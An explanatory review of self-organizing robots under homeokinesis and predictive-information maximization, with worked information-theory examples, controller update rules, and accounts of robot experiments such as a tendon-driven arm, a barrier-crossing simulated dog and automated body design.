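# Predictive information and homeokinesis: purposeful-looking robot behavior without a task

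## Behavior without a task: the robot, its sensors and predictive information

*Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* (Der and Martius, 2016) describes a robot arm whose motors pull on tendons, roughly as muscles do. The arm began to shake a bottle half full of water when given one, and to turn a wheel when connected to one. The controller and its settings were the same both times, and nothing in them referred to bottles, wheels, shaking or turning.

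The arm belongs to a line of research on self-organizing robots that was then about two decades old. These robots have no task and receive no reward. A rule that uses only their own sensor readings adjusts how they move, and the resulting behavior often looks purposeful. The best-known rules come from two principles. Homeokinesis adapts a robot so that it responds sensitively to its sensors but stays predictable to its own internal model. In their book *The Playful Machine*, Der and Martius (2012) report that a dog-like robot adapted this way ended up jumping or climbing over a barrier. The other principle is to maximize predictive information, the information that past sensor readings carry about future ones. In their paper on the arm, Der and Martius acknowledge that an observer will be tempted to see intentions in such behavior, but say they put none in.

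### The sensorimotor loop

Every robot of this kind runs the same cycle, called the sensorimotor loop. The sensors produce readings, the controller turns them into motor commands, the commands move the body, the body pushes against its surroundings, and the outcome changes the next readings.

A robot can respond to a wall without a sensor that detects walls. Suppose a wheel's only sensor measures how fast it turns, and the controller uses each reading to set a target speed for the motor. On open floor, the wheel comes close to the target speed. Against a wall, the wheel stalls, so the next reading falls short of the target and the controller sends a different command. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) describes a snake-like robot that senses only the state of its own actuators. The robot pushes movable blocks around, reverses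 when it hits a wall and turns when it climbs a slope.

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, represent the loop of sensing and acting as a causal graph. The state of the world determines the sensor reading, apart from chance. The reading leads to an action, and the action and the present state of the world together produce the next state. The "world" here includes the robot's own body, because the controller has access to a leg, as to a wall, only through sensor readings. The full graph also includes memory, which most work on predictive information leaves out. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in the recent primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, note that researchers have so far applied the principle to memoryless agents, whose commands depend only on the present reading. Such a robot retains its past only in the controller's settings,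 which past readings have altered.

The controller is usually very small. In the robots of Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, it is a neural network with a single layer:

a = tanh(C s + h)

Each motor has one artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the present sensor readings s, adds a threshold and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The results are the motor commands a. Table C holds the weights and list h holds the thresholds. Given the same body and surroundings, the robot's behavior changes only when C or h changes.

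Alongside the controller the robot has a forward model, a learned predictor of its next readings from its present readings and commands. Martius and colleagues use a linear one:

predicted next s = V a + T s + b

After each step, the robot compares the prediction with the actual reading and adjusts V, T and b slightly to reduce the squared error. A linear model is a crude description of a jointed body in contact with the ground, so the researchers use a high learning rate to keep refitting the model to what the robot is currently doing.

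### What the body contributes

Because the controller is so small, much of the robot's behavior has to come from its body. Embodiment is the body's role in shaping behavior through its masses, joints, springs and motor strengths, and the ways it can touch its surroundings. *On the Role of Embodiment for Self-Organizing Robots* (Der, 2014) gives an example in which this role is unusually easy to see because the controller never changes.

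Der simulated a humanoid with 17 motorized joints and gave each joint its own controller, a single neuron that received only that joint's angle. All 17 neurons used the same fixed constant, and they were not connected to each other. Der hung the robot from a spring like a bungee jumper. Once the constant was negative enough, the arms, legs and hips began to move in a regular pattern that looked like running, with fixed phase relations between the limbs.

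With a negative constant, each motor pushes against the present angle of its joint. Because the motors are weak and the limbs have inertia, a joint swings past its center, receives the opposite command and swings back. Each swing also jolts the neighboring limbs through the body, and these jolts synchronize the joints. Der still chose the constant by hand and had to smooth the sensor readings over a few steps. Other starting pushes could produce other patterns, though running was the dominant one. When the robot lay on the ground, the same controllers produced nothing of interest.

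The behavior depends on feedback as much as on the body. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (2015) treats controller, body and surroundings as one system and reports that motion stops when the feedback cycle fails. Similarly, when the tendon-driven arm's controller is cut off from the sensors, no activity remains in the controller either. The wheel-turning therefore can't be found in the controller alone, because it exists only while arm, wheel and controller act on one another.

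### Entropy, mutual information and predictive information

The constant in the controller of Der's suspended humanoid never changes. To develop new behavior, a robot needs a way to change its controller, and without a task, the direction of change has to come from the sensor readings. Predictive information (PI) can provide this direction. Defining it takes three steps from information theory, which Crutchfield and Feldman set out in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*.

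Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time has about 0.88. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

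Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and swapping X and Y does not change it. It is zero when the two variables are independent, including when one of them never varies.

Predictive information applies this to a stream of data cut at the present moment. In 2001 Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, defined it as the mutual information between the stream's past and its future:

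I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

Physicists already knew predictive information (PI) by other names. Zahedi and colleagues trace "effective measure complexity" to Grassberger in 1986 and "excess entropy" to Crutchfield and Young in 1989. Bialek and colleagues, who were interested in learning and statistical physics, showed that PI grows more slowly than the total information in a recording, so most of the information in a long recording has no bearing on its future.

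For a robot, the first term on the right is the variety of its future sensor readings, and the second is how much of that variety remains unpredictable from past readings. PI is high when the first term is large and the second is small.

A robot's commands produce much of its sensor stream, so changing the controller parameters C and h also changes the stream and its PI. PI can therefore serve as a rule for behavior as well as a measure of complexity, because the robot can adjust C and h to raise it. Someone who records the weather can measure its PI but cannot raise it.

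No robot can collect statistics on its entire past and future, so researchers use a shorter quantity, the one-step PI, which is the mutual information between two successive readings:

I(S′; S) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S)

with S the present reading and S′ the next. It equals the full PI when the stream is a Markov process, meaning that the present reading already contains everything in the past that helps to predict the next one. Bialek and colleagues derive this case directly. Robot sensors seldom satisfy the condition. A joint angle, for instance, leaves out the speed at which the joint is moving, and the previous reading would help to supply it. Zahedi and colleagues say outright that the one-step value will not come close to the true PI of an embodied system, and Martius and colleagues simply adopt it as the definition of what their robots are to increase. Results about robots that "maximize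 predictive information" are therefore, strictly, results about this stand-in.

Zahedi and colleagues show that the robot can compute this stand-in from three things: how often each reading occurs, how likely the controller is to issue each command given a reading, and a learned model of which reading follows a given reading and command. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the commands gives the joint probability of the present and next reading, which determines the one-step PI. The calculation uses no position, distance or other outside measurement.

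### A sensor with two values

The simplest example is a sensor that reads either 0 or 1. Suppose first that it reads each value half the time, so the entropy of the next reading is 1 bit. The predictive information then depends on how much the present reading helps to predict the next.

Let the sensor keep its value with probability 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1. The uncertainty left after seeing the present reading is

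−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the one-step PI is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. The same arithmetic covers the other cases, including a sensor that is stuck and therefore has no entropy to begin with.

| Behavior of the sensor | Entropy of next reading | Entropy left, given present reading | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps its value with probability 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
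| Switches with probability 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Alternates strictly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stuck at one value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five streams are Markov processes, so their one-step PI equals their full PI. The coin has zero PI because it is unpredictable, even though it varies as much as a two-valued sensor can. The stuck sensor is perfectly predictable, but its PI is also zero because its value never changes. Strict alternation reaches the maximum one-step PI, which is the logarithm of the number of values the sensor can take, or 1 bit for two values.

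The two middle streams have the same PI, although one keeps the same value for ten steps on average and the other changes at almost every step. PI depends only on how well one reading predicts the next, not on what is being predicted. If the sensor were a bumper, a robot that hit a wall at every second step would have a PI of one bit, while a robot that never hit a wall would have a PI of zero.

PI is deliberately defined without reference to what the signals mean. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite Oudeyer and Kaplan's widely accepted definition of intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from the agent's own experience with no outside task. Under that definition, a measure qualifies only if it compares signals without presupposing their meaning. PI qualifies because it doesn't depend on whether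 a channel carries, for example, temperature or battery charge. It also stays the same when a sensor's units change, so researchers can move one rule from robot to robot without retuning it to the new sensors' scales.

One-step predictive information (PI), the stand-in for the full PI, can miss patterns that span more than two readings. Suppose the sensor repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. Anyone who has watched for a few steps can predict it perfectly. Crutchfield and Feldman prove that a cycle of p steps has a PI of log₂ p bits, so the full PI here is 2 bits. The one-step PI, however, is zero. A 0 is followed by 0 as often as by 1, and the same holds for a 1, so the present reading alone doesn't help predict the next. Crutchfield and Feldman also discuss a sequence in which every two random binary digits are followed by a third that is 1 only if the two differ. The whole sequence again has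 2 bits of PI, but neighboring digits share none.

The PI estimate also depends on the length of the recording. A sensor that keeps its value with probability 0.99 has a one-step PI of about 0.92 bits over a long run. Over twenty steps it will usually not switch at all, and an estimate from those steps alone would then be zero, as if the sensor were stuck. A robot whose behavior keeps changing has no long steady run to measure, so Martius and colleagues developed a variant for short moving windows, the time-local predictive information (TiPI).

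### Three senses of "goal-free"

Martius and colleagues refer to "goal-free exploration". In *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, Der and Martius (2015) say that seemingly purposeful behavior develops in their robots "without specifying any purpose or goal". The phrases are similar, but a robot can lack a goal in three different senses, and establishing one does not establish the others.

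In this report, a robot is "task-free" if it has no external task, meaning that nothing in its controller, or in whatever shapes the controller, refers to an outcome in the world such as distance travelled. Researchers may still measure the distance afterwards, provided the measurement never feeds back into the robot. The armband, a jointed ring that Martius and colleagues drove with TiPI, is task-free, although it rolls along and turns back at walls. Other researchers used artificial evolution to make the same ring roll, with a fitness score written for that purpose, so their version is not task-free. Task-free robots still depend on human choices, and Scheunemann and colleagues concede that a motivation people install in a robot is, strictly speaking, extrinsic to it.

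A robot may also lack an internal representation of an outcome, meaning a stored or computed description of a state to bring about, against which it checks its progress. The small controllers described above have no such representation; they map present readings to commands. The forward model represents the future one step ahead, but no part of the robot marks any predicted reading as the one to reach.

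Finally, a robot may have no objective function, a number that its rule for change raises or lowers. Robots that maximize PI have one, and so do homeokinetic robots, whose rule lowers a particular kind of prediction error. The rule in the 2015 paper by Der and Martius is harder to classify. It changes each connection according to how sensor values change together, and they present it as doing without intrinsic motivation, curiosity or a reward system. A year later, in the paper on the tendon-driven arm, they showed that under simplifying assumptions the same rule also follows from reducing a squared mismatch between two signals, and they left readers free to call that an intrinsic motivation. Whether a robot has an objective function can thus depend partly on how someone writes its rule. Der's humanoid on its spring more clearly lacks one, because nothing in its controller changes and so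 it has no rule for change.

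## Homeokinetic robots: sensitive and predictable at once

Der and Liebscher, in *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, explain why a robot's controller fails if it shares the forward model's objective of reducing prediction error. A robot that stands still in a room where nothing moves can predict its next readings perfectly, so the controller can succeed by doing nothing. Der and Martius, in *The Playful Machine*, call this the "lazy robot effect". Theories that explain behavior in general as the avoidance of surprise face the same objection.

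Minimizing the prediction error can still produce behavior if something else keeps the robot moving. Der and Liebscher gave a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with infrared sensors, a constant forward speed and let a single neuron control only its turning. Its crude forward model predicted that no sensor reading would change. Within a few minutes the robot could learn to follow a wall, which keeps the readings nearly constant. After a person had held a table tennis ball in front of it for a while, it learned to keep the ball between its front sensors as it drove, even with one front sensor damaged. Without the forward speed set by the researchers, however, minimizing the error would not have made the robot leave its starting place.

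### From homeostasis to homeokinesis

A controller that only reduces prediction error is a kind of homeostat. The physiologist Walter Cannon used "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps conditions such as temperature steady despite disturbances, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned the idea into a principle for building adaptive machines. The principle works well for a thermostat, but it tends to keep a robot at rest, because rest is the easiest condition to keep steady.

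In 1999, Der, with Steinmetz and Pasemann, proposed homeokinesis as a counterpart to homeostasis for systems in motion. *Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization* (Martius, Der and Herrmann, 2014) explains that homeostasis keeps things fixed, while homeokinesis keeps them moving. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) traces the idea to the physicists Soodak and Iberall, who proposed "homeokinetics" in *Science* in 1978 as a physical science of complex systems. Der and Liebscher name Cannon and Ashby as forerunners but do not cite Soodak and Iberall.

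A small change to the mathematics got the robots moving. Der and Liebscher measured how well the model reconstructs the previous reading instead of how well it predicts the next one. According to Der's summary in *Homeokinesis*, a robot with a predictive model becomes active only if someone supplies a drive from outside, while a robot with a retrospective model develops the drive by itself.

### The time-loop error

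To see why, put the controller and the forward model together into one function that turns the present reading into a prediction of the next:

ψ(s) = V tanh(C s + h) + T s + b

The actual next reading s′ differs from this by the prediction error ξ:

s′ = ψ(s) + ξ

Let ŝ be the present reading that would have made the prediction correct, so that ψ(ŝ) = s′. The time-loop error is the squared distance between ŝ and the robot's actual reading s. The name refers to going forward in time from s to s′ through the world, then back from s′ to ŝ through the model.

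The calculation needs the loop Jacobian L, a matrix that gives the change in the predicted next readings for a small change in the present ones. As long as the error is small,

ψ(ŝ) ≈ ψ(s) + L(ŝ − s)

Since ψ(ŝ) must equal ψ(s) + ξ, it follows that L(ŝ − s) = ξ, or ŝ − s = L⁻¹ξ. The squared length of this difference is the time-loop error:

E = ξᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹ξ

With one sensor and one motor, ξ and L are ordinary numbers and E = ξ²/L².

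| Sensitivity L | Prediction error ξ | Error carried back, ξ/L | Time-loop error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

When L is 0.5, the loop halves any difference between readings, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 0.2 one step earlier. When L is 2, the loop doubles differences, so the same error corresponds to a difference of only 0.05 one step earlier, and E is 16 times smaller. The last row shows that a robot that is four times as sensitive can make prediction errors four times as large for the same E.

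A robot therefore no longer benefits from doing nothing. If its readings have almost no effect on what happens next, L is close to zero, and dividing by L² turns even slight sensor noise into a large time-loop error.

With several sensors, L has strong and weak directions, and the weak ones contribute most of E. Suppose two independent channels have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 and each has a prediction error of 0.1. E is then 0.0025 + 0.04, so about 94 percent of it comes from the weaker channel, and lowering E mostly means strengthening that channel. This helps explain why activity spreads through a whole body instead of staying in one joint. *Self-Organization of Exploratory Control* (Martius, Hesse and Herrmann, 2010) describes this spread as a provable consequence.

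The formula has two practical difficulties. If a robot has more sensors than motors, L may have no inverse, so researchers use an approximate one, the pseudoinverse. The forward model is also ambiguous. Because the commands are a function of the readings, the model can predict the next reading either through V (from the commands) or through T (from the previous reading). If the model relied only on T, changing the controller would hardly affect L. Martius, Der and Herrmann therefore bias the model's learning toward V.

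### What stops the growth

If the whole loop were linear, sensitivity would increase without limit. Der and Liebscher consider a robot whose next speed is c times its present speed, plus noise ξ. The rule reduces ξ²/c², which always means raising c. While c is below 1, any movement dies away. Once c passes 1, a tiny disturbance grows at every step and the robot drives off, forward or backward depending on the noise. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because neither the robot nor the rule is biased toward one direction.

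The tanh function in the controller provides the limit. Suppose the command is a = tanh(c s + h) and the wheel's next speed equals the command apart from noise. The sensitivity is then

L = c(1 − a²)

At rest, a is zero and L equals c. Near top speed, a approaches 1 and L falls toward zero, because a neuron close to its maximum output barely responds to a change in its input. With c = 2 and h = 0, the robot would settle at about 96 percent of top speed, where L is about 0.17. At that speed, a prediction error of 0.1 gives a time-loop error of about 0.36, compared with 0.0025 at rest with the same c.

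So the rule raises c when the robot is slow and lowers it when the robot is too fast. The two effects balance when c × s × a = 1/2. For steady motion with h held at zero, this gives a c of about 1.19 and a speed of about 65 percent of the maximum, which matches the value Martius, Der and Herrmann give for the simplified case. But the rule also shifts the threshold h away from zero, in the direction that opposes the current command, so the robot eventually slows down and reverses.

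Predictability enters the rule through the size of each change to the controller. The robot treats the latest prediction error as fixed and works out only how to change L, but the squared error multiplies every change. The robot therefore soon leaves a behavior that the model predicts badly and stays longer in one that it predicts well (Martius and Herrmann, 2012, *Variants of guided self-organization for robot control*). Sensor noise keeps the prediction error from reaching zero, so the controller never stops changing, and it changes about as fast as the robot moves.

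Martius and colleagues later used time-local predictive information (TiPI) to give homeokinesis a basis in information theory. Their rule pushes a single sensor and motor in the same direction and avoids inverting matrices.

### What the robots did

Der and Liebscher tested the rule on real hardware, using one neuron to control the forward speed of the Khepera and of a larger wheeled robot, the Pioneer. Each robot drove back and forth over irregular distances. When an obstacle stalled its wheels, the prediction error jumped. Because that error multiplies the change in the controller, the robot reversed almost immediately. Der and Liebscher remark that an uninformed observer would say the robot feels obstacles through its wheels. They also report that the robot did not get stuck in corners, though they give no count of trials. They then tried to have the Pioneer follow a ball using a camera.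 This went less well than the earlier ball experiment with the Khepera, mainly because longer delays in the Pioneer's control system disrupted their method of estimating the gradient.

A simulated spherical robot had more ways to move. Motors slide three weights inside it, each along its own axis, to shift the center of gravity. The robot started at rest, and for some time its only activity was sensor noise. As its sensitivity increased, the noise grew into a roll. In a ten-minute recording plotted by Martius, Der and Herrmann, the robot rolled around each of its internal axes in turn, then around another axis, and later returned to two of these modes. It had no built-in information about rolling. Its body makes rolling easy to sustain and predict, so the robot keeps rolling for longer than it keeps up other movements.

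Martius, Der and Herrmann also measured the sensitivity of a cricket-like robot with 12 motorized joints. In theory, homeokinesis should bring the loop close to a critical state, in which small disturbances neither die out nor grow. In that state, the largest eigenvalue of the linearized loop, which measures growth per step along its dominant direction, is 1. They found an average of about 1.2, in one run at each of several noise levels, and attributed the excess to the saturating neurons and to collisions between the feet and the ground. The measurement supports the claim about how the loop works, but it does not show that the robot's swaying and jumping are useful for anything.

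*Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis* (Der, 2008) describes the most purposeful-looking behavior. Der placed a simulated dog inside three concentric square barriers of increasing height. A large weightless box on its back kept it from tipping over. The dog's sensors measured only its joint angles, so it could detect a barrier only when one got in the way of a leg. It crossed the first barrier soon after it became active. The second was about half as high as the clearance under its body, and the dog spent a long time moving its legs back and forth across the top before it got over. About an hour after the start it was working at the third, which it also climbed over.

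Der says that the dog was not trying to cross anything and often turned back. The rule keeps the legs active and responsive to whatever they touch, which makes a crossing more likely. Other simulated bodies looked just as purposeful. A snake in a narrow pit sometimes pulled itself into a tight bundle and uncoiled so fast that it nearly jumped out. Two humanoids in a small arena appeared to wrestle, although each robot's controller used only that robot's joint angles and contained nothing about an opponent.

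Der presents these results through descriptions, still pictures and videos, and says that the paper is not meant as a conclusive account of finished work. He gives rough times for the dog, but no crossing rate and no comparison with a dog whose legs move at random. The videos show that the dog sometimes crosses the fence, but not how much homeokinesis contributes, since a strong body thrashing about inside a low fence will sometimes get out anyway. *The Playful Machine* also relies on videos, but Der and Martius supply their simulator and nearly 30 experiments, so readers can rerun the behavior.

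In *The DIAMOND Model*, Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues (2020) measured how much ground a homeokinetic robot covers. They divided a simulated hilly landscape into 100 squares and counted the squares that a four-wheeled robot visited, averaging five runs for each setting. Coverage stayed below 50 percent in every case. A single homeokinetic controller did about equally well on flat and hilly ground. A stack of several controllers, each treating the one below as its environment, covered more than a single controller. In a separate test, a spherical robot with a single controller mostly followed the wall of its arena.

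### Steering a robot without taking over

Homeokinetic behavior comes and goes, and no one can predict which movement will come next or how long it will last. To make it more useful, Martius and Herrmann developed guided self-organization, which biases the robot toward some behaviors while the homeokinetic rule keeps running. *Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (Martius and Herrmann, 2011) describes three ways to do this.

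A reward can change the speed of learning. Behaviors with small errors last longer, so the robot can make desirable behavior persist by scaling the error down during that behavior and up otherwise. With a reward for speed, the spherical robot rolled faster and a snake robot with 20 degrees of freedom developed several ways of crawling. With a reward for rotation, the spherical robot drove in curves or spun.

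Teaching signals give the robot target values for its motors or sensors. The distance from the targets defines a second error, E_G, and the controller follows a mixture of the two gradients:

ΔC = −ε[(1 − γ) ∂E/∂C + γ Q ∂E_G/∂C]

Here ε is the update rate, and the guidance factor γ runs from 0 (pure homeokinesis) to 1 (pure teaching). The matrix Q, computed from the sensitivity of the loop, rescales the second gradient. Without Q, no fixed value of γ would work, because the time-loop error can vary by several orders of magnitude during a run and would sometimes be much larger or much smaller than the teaching term.

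Martius, Der and Herrmann tried this on a simulated four-wheeled robot with a camera, in a circular corridor with five balls. The teaching signal specified a ball in the middle of the image, as large as possible. At first the signal had no effect, because the forward model had not yet learned how the wheels altered the picture. Once the model had learned this from the robot's movements, the robot began to steer toward balls and push them. Over ten half-hour simulations per setting, moderate guidance raised the average time with a ball in sight from about 100 seconds to 600. The distance the balls traveled rose from almost nothing to about 100 laps of the corridor. With γ at 1 and homeokinesis switched off, the robot failed to move in a coordinated way, because the homeokinetic rule produced the movement that the teaching signal shaped.

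The homeokinetic rule also limits how closely a robot follows its teaching. When the researchers taught the spherical robot to roll around one chosen axis, it did so up to 75 percent of the time, while an unguided robot favored no axis. During this roll, the teaching error almost disappears. The homeokinetic rule then gradually increases the influence of the sensor whose reading barely changes, until the roll becomes unstable and the robot switches to another motion.

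The third kind of guidance uses an assumed symmetry. Martius and Herrmann used the motor command of each wheel on a two-wheeled robot as the teaching signal for the other wheel. The robot then drove straighter and covered more of a cluttered arena, and it could still drive either forward or backward.

A robot given a reward for speed or a target image of a ball has a task, because both specify an outcome. It is less clear whether a robot given a symmetry rule does. A rule that two motors should do the same thing specifies no outcome, but Martius and Herrmann chose it because they wanted the robot to travel straight and cover ground. A designer's goal can therefore shape a robot's behavior without being programmed as a goal.

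### Testing new bodies

Researchers have recently put homeokinesis to practical use in designing robots automatically. An evolutionary search generates thousands of bodies, and each needs a controller before anyone can tell whether it moves well. Training one for every body takes a great deal of computing. But a homeokinetic controller can be set up from just the number of sensors and motors, and it can get a new body moving within a single trial.

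Le Goff and Smith (2024), in *Efficient and Diverse Generative Robot Designs using Evolution and Intrinsic Motivation*, built this into a method called Morpho-Evolution with Homeokinesis (MEHK). They report that it can generate and test 10,000 designs in 40 hours on 64 processors, while a method they cite based on deep reinforcement learning needed 1,152 processors and produced only 4,000 designs.

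In the 2026 version, each simulated robot has a chassis with up to eight wheels, limbs, sensors or castors attached. It gets 20 minutes in an arena four metres square, and its score is the share of 256 floor tiles that it visits. To keep the designs varied, the search sorts them by features such as size and number of wheels, and keeps the best one of each kind. A single run tried 10,000 designs and kept nearly 4,000 distinct robots. The best visited about half of a flat floor, and 14 to 20 percent of a floor with cracks. Most of the top robots on the flat floor had wheels and at most one limb, while most of those on the cracked floor had one to three limbs.

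The controller in these experiments has no task. It lowers the time-loop error and receives no information about tiles. But the search over robot bodies does have a task, covering the floor, and a body that covers more of it is more likely to survive and leave descendants. When a winning robot drives purposefully across the arena, the homeokinetic rule explains why it moves, but selection for coverage helps explain why its body can get so far. On the flat floor, some robots may have earned their scores along the walls. Visits to tiles peak at the edge of the arena, which Le Goff and colleagues take as a sign that the robots often dragged along the walls or got stuck against them.

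## One neuron and one sensor: how the predictive-information rule works

Der and Liebscher derived the homeokinetic rule by carrying a prediction error back in time. Martius and colleagues later reached almost the same rule from predictive information (PI). The two are easiest to compare in a robot with one wheel, one neuron and one sensor, which measures the wheel's speed:

s′ = tanh(C s + h) + ξ

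Here s is the present reading and s′ is the next. The neuron's output, a = tanh(C s + h), sets the target speed, and the error ξ represents slip, friction and sensor noise. The weight C is the strength of the feedback from one speed to the next, and the threshold h biases the motion toward one direction. Because the body is so simple, the rule that changes C and h accounts for nearly everything the system does.

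### Linear feedback runs away

At low speeds the tanh function is almost a straight line. With h at zero, the loop then reduces to

s′ = L s + ξ

where L, the loop Jacobian, is a single constant number. Ay, Der and Prokopenko calculated PI exactly for linear systems, in a working paper that became *Information-driven self-organization* (2011).

Suppose the errors are Gaussian, independent of one another, and have variance σ². If L lies between −1 and 1, the readings settle into a steady distribution with some variance v. Each step multiplies the old variance by L² and adds σ², so v = L²v + σ², which gives v = σ²/(1 − L²). The stream is a Markov process, so its one-step PI is also its full PI. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, and the constants cancel:

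PI = ½ ln v − ½ ln σ² = −½ ln(1 − L²)

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

| L | Variance of the readings, relative to the noise | PI (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.96 |

PI does not depend on the strength of the noise. It depends on how long the loop keeps a disturbance going, because a persistent disturbance makes the readings more varied and each reading a better predictor of the next. Stronger feedback therefore always increases PI. At L = 1 the readings wander without limit, their variance is infinite, and PI diverges. A robot that followed this gradient would keep strengthening its feedback until its speed grew uncontrollably.

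The linear theory gives a more useful result for two-dimensional systems. Ay, Der and Prokopenko studied one with a latent oscillation, a rhythm built into the system that the controller does not excite at first, and found that raising PI amplified it. Martius and colleagues describe the controller as going into resonance with this oscillation, and the result encouraged them to try the principle on real bodies, which are not linear.

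With the tanh function restored, the command stays between −1 and 1, so the variance of the readings cannot exceed 1 + σ², and PI cannot exceed ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²). For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this limit is about 2.3 nats. A very large C would leave PI well below the limit, because the readings would cluster around full speed forward and full speed backward. Each reading would then predict little about the next except its direction, which provides at most 1 bit of information, or 0.69 nats. With this much noise, PI is highest at some moderate strength of feedback.

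### A window of two steps

The calculation above needs a steady distribution of readings, which a robot that keeps changing never has. Martius and colleagues therefore take the distribution from the forward model. They fix the reading at the start of a short moving window and work out what would happen if the robot ran through that window many times, always from the same reading but with different errors. The one-step PI of these imagined repetitions is the time-local predictive information (TiPI):

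TiPI = I(S(t); S(t−1) | S(t−τ) = s(t−τ))

The window is τ steps long. TiPI uses the starting reading that actually occurred, so its value is specific to the robot's current situation, whereas ordinary conditional mutual information averages over all possible starting readings.

A window of two steps contains three readings, s₀, s₁ and s₂, of which s₀ is given. Without errors, the model ψ would predict ψ(s₀) for the first step and ψ(ψ(s₀)) for the second. Call the deviations from these predictions δ₁ and δ₂. The predictions are fixed numbers, so subtracting them shifts the distributions without changing the information that one reading carries about the other. The first deviation is just the first error. The loop then multiplies it by its sensitivity and adds a new error:

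δ₁ = ξ₁

δ₂ ≈ L ξ₁ + ξ₂

For Gaussian errors, TiPI is once again a difference of two entropies:

TiPI = ½ ln |Σ| − ½ ln |D|

With many sensors, Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations at the end of the window, D is the covariance matrix of a single step's errors, and the bars denote determinants. With one sensor, both are ordinary variances. The variance of δ₂ is σ²(1 + L²), and once δ₁ is given, only the variance σ² of the new error remains. So

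TiPI = ½ ln(1 + L²)

A one-step window would give zero, because the earlier of its two readings is already given and there is nothing left to learn about it. Each additional step adds another term to the sum 1 + L² + L⁴ + …. For a constant L below 1, the infinite sum equals 1/(1 − L²), which gives the formula for the linear case again. At L = 0.99, the two-step value is 0.34 nats, compared with 1.96 for an infinite window, and it stays finite when L passes 1.

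In this small system, TiPI goes up exactly when the size of L goes up. So TiPI, defined as the difference between variety and unpredictability, here measures how strongly the loop responds to a disturbance.

### The changes to C and h

From the tanh function, L = C(1 − a²). Differentiating gives ∂L/∂C = L(1/C − 2sa) and ∂L/∂h = −2aL, and moving C and h a little way up the TiPI gradient at each step means

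ΔC = εγ(1/(2C) − s a)

Δh = −εγ a

γ = 2L²/(1 + L²)

where ε is the update rate. As under homeokinesis, h moves against the present command, and C rises at low speed and falls at high speed.

Neuroscientists would recognize the two parts of the C rule. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the signals on its two sides are active together, and an anti-Hebbian rule weakens it. For a robot with many sensors and motors, Martius and colleagues write the change in the weight from sensor j to motor neuron i as

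ΔCᵢⱼ = ε(δμᵢ δsⱼ − γᵢ aᵢ sⱼ)

The first product, the Hebbian one, multiplies the deviation δsⱼ at the input by δμᵢ, the later deviation translated back through the forward model to the motor neuron. If a small deviation at a sensor tends to grow into a larger one through this neuron, the connection gets stronger and such deviations grow more next time. With one neuron, this product averages γ/(2C).

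The other product is the neuron's output times its input, with a minus sign. It weakens the connection when both are large, which keeps the neuron away from the flat ends of the tanh curve, where it barely responds to the sensor. Like the first product, it therefore makes the loop more sensitive, rather than making behavior predictable.

Martius and colleagues point out that their rule is very similar in form to one Bell and Sejnowski published in 1995, which maximizes the information between a single neuron's input and output. Their rule covers the whole sensorimotor loop, so the "output" includes how the body and its surroundings respond to the command. The neuron's average activity also depends on the loop, whereas a related rule by Triesch sets that average in advance.

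### One turn of the cycle

Hold C at 1.1 and let only h change. Martius and colleagues picture the state of the system as a ball in a landscape whose height is

U(z) = z²/2 − C ln cosh z − h z

where z = C s + h is the neuron's total input. When C is below 1 and h is zero, the landscape has one valley, at rest. Above 1 it has two, for forward and backward motion, with a hump between them. A negative h tilts the landscape toward backward motion.

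At h = 0, the forward valley lies at a speed of about 0.50, where L is about 0.82. Since the command is positive, the rule lowers h. The valley gets shallower, the wheel slows down, and L rises. At h ≈ −0.02, the valley and the hump merge and disappear. The speed is still 0.30 at that point, but without the valley to hold it, the ball rolls through zero into the backward valley. The command is now negative, so h starts to rise. It passes zero with the wheel still running backward, and at h ≈ +0.02 the backward valley disappears too.

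| Stage | h | Speed | L | TiPI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward valley, landscape level | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Forward valley disappears | −0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Command passes zero | below −0.02 | near 0 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| Arrival in backward valley | about −0.02 | −0.57 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Landscape level again | 0 | −0.50 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Backward valley disappears | +0.02 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

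These values assume that h changes slowly enough for the speed to keep up. With an update rate of 0.001, h takes a little over fifty steps to fall from zero to −0.02. h keeps falling during the further steps the wheel needs to change direction, so the actual swing is somewhat wider.

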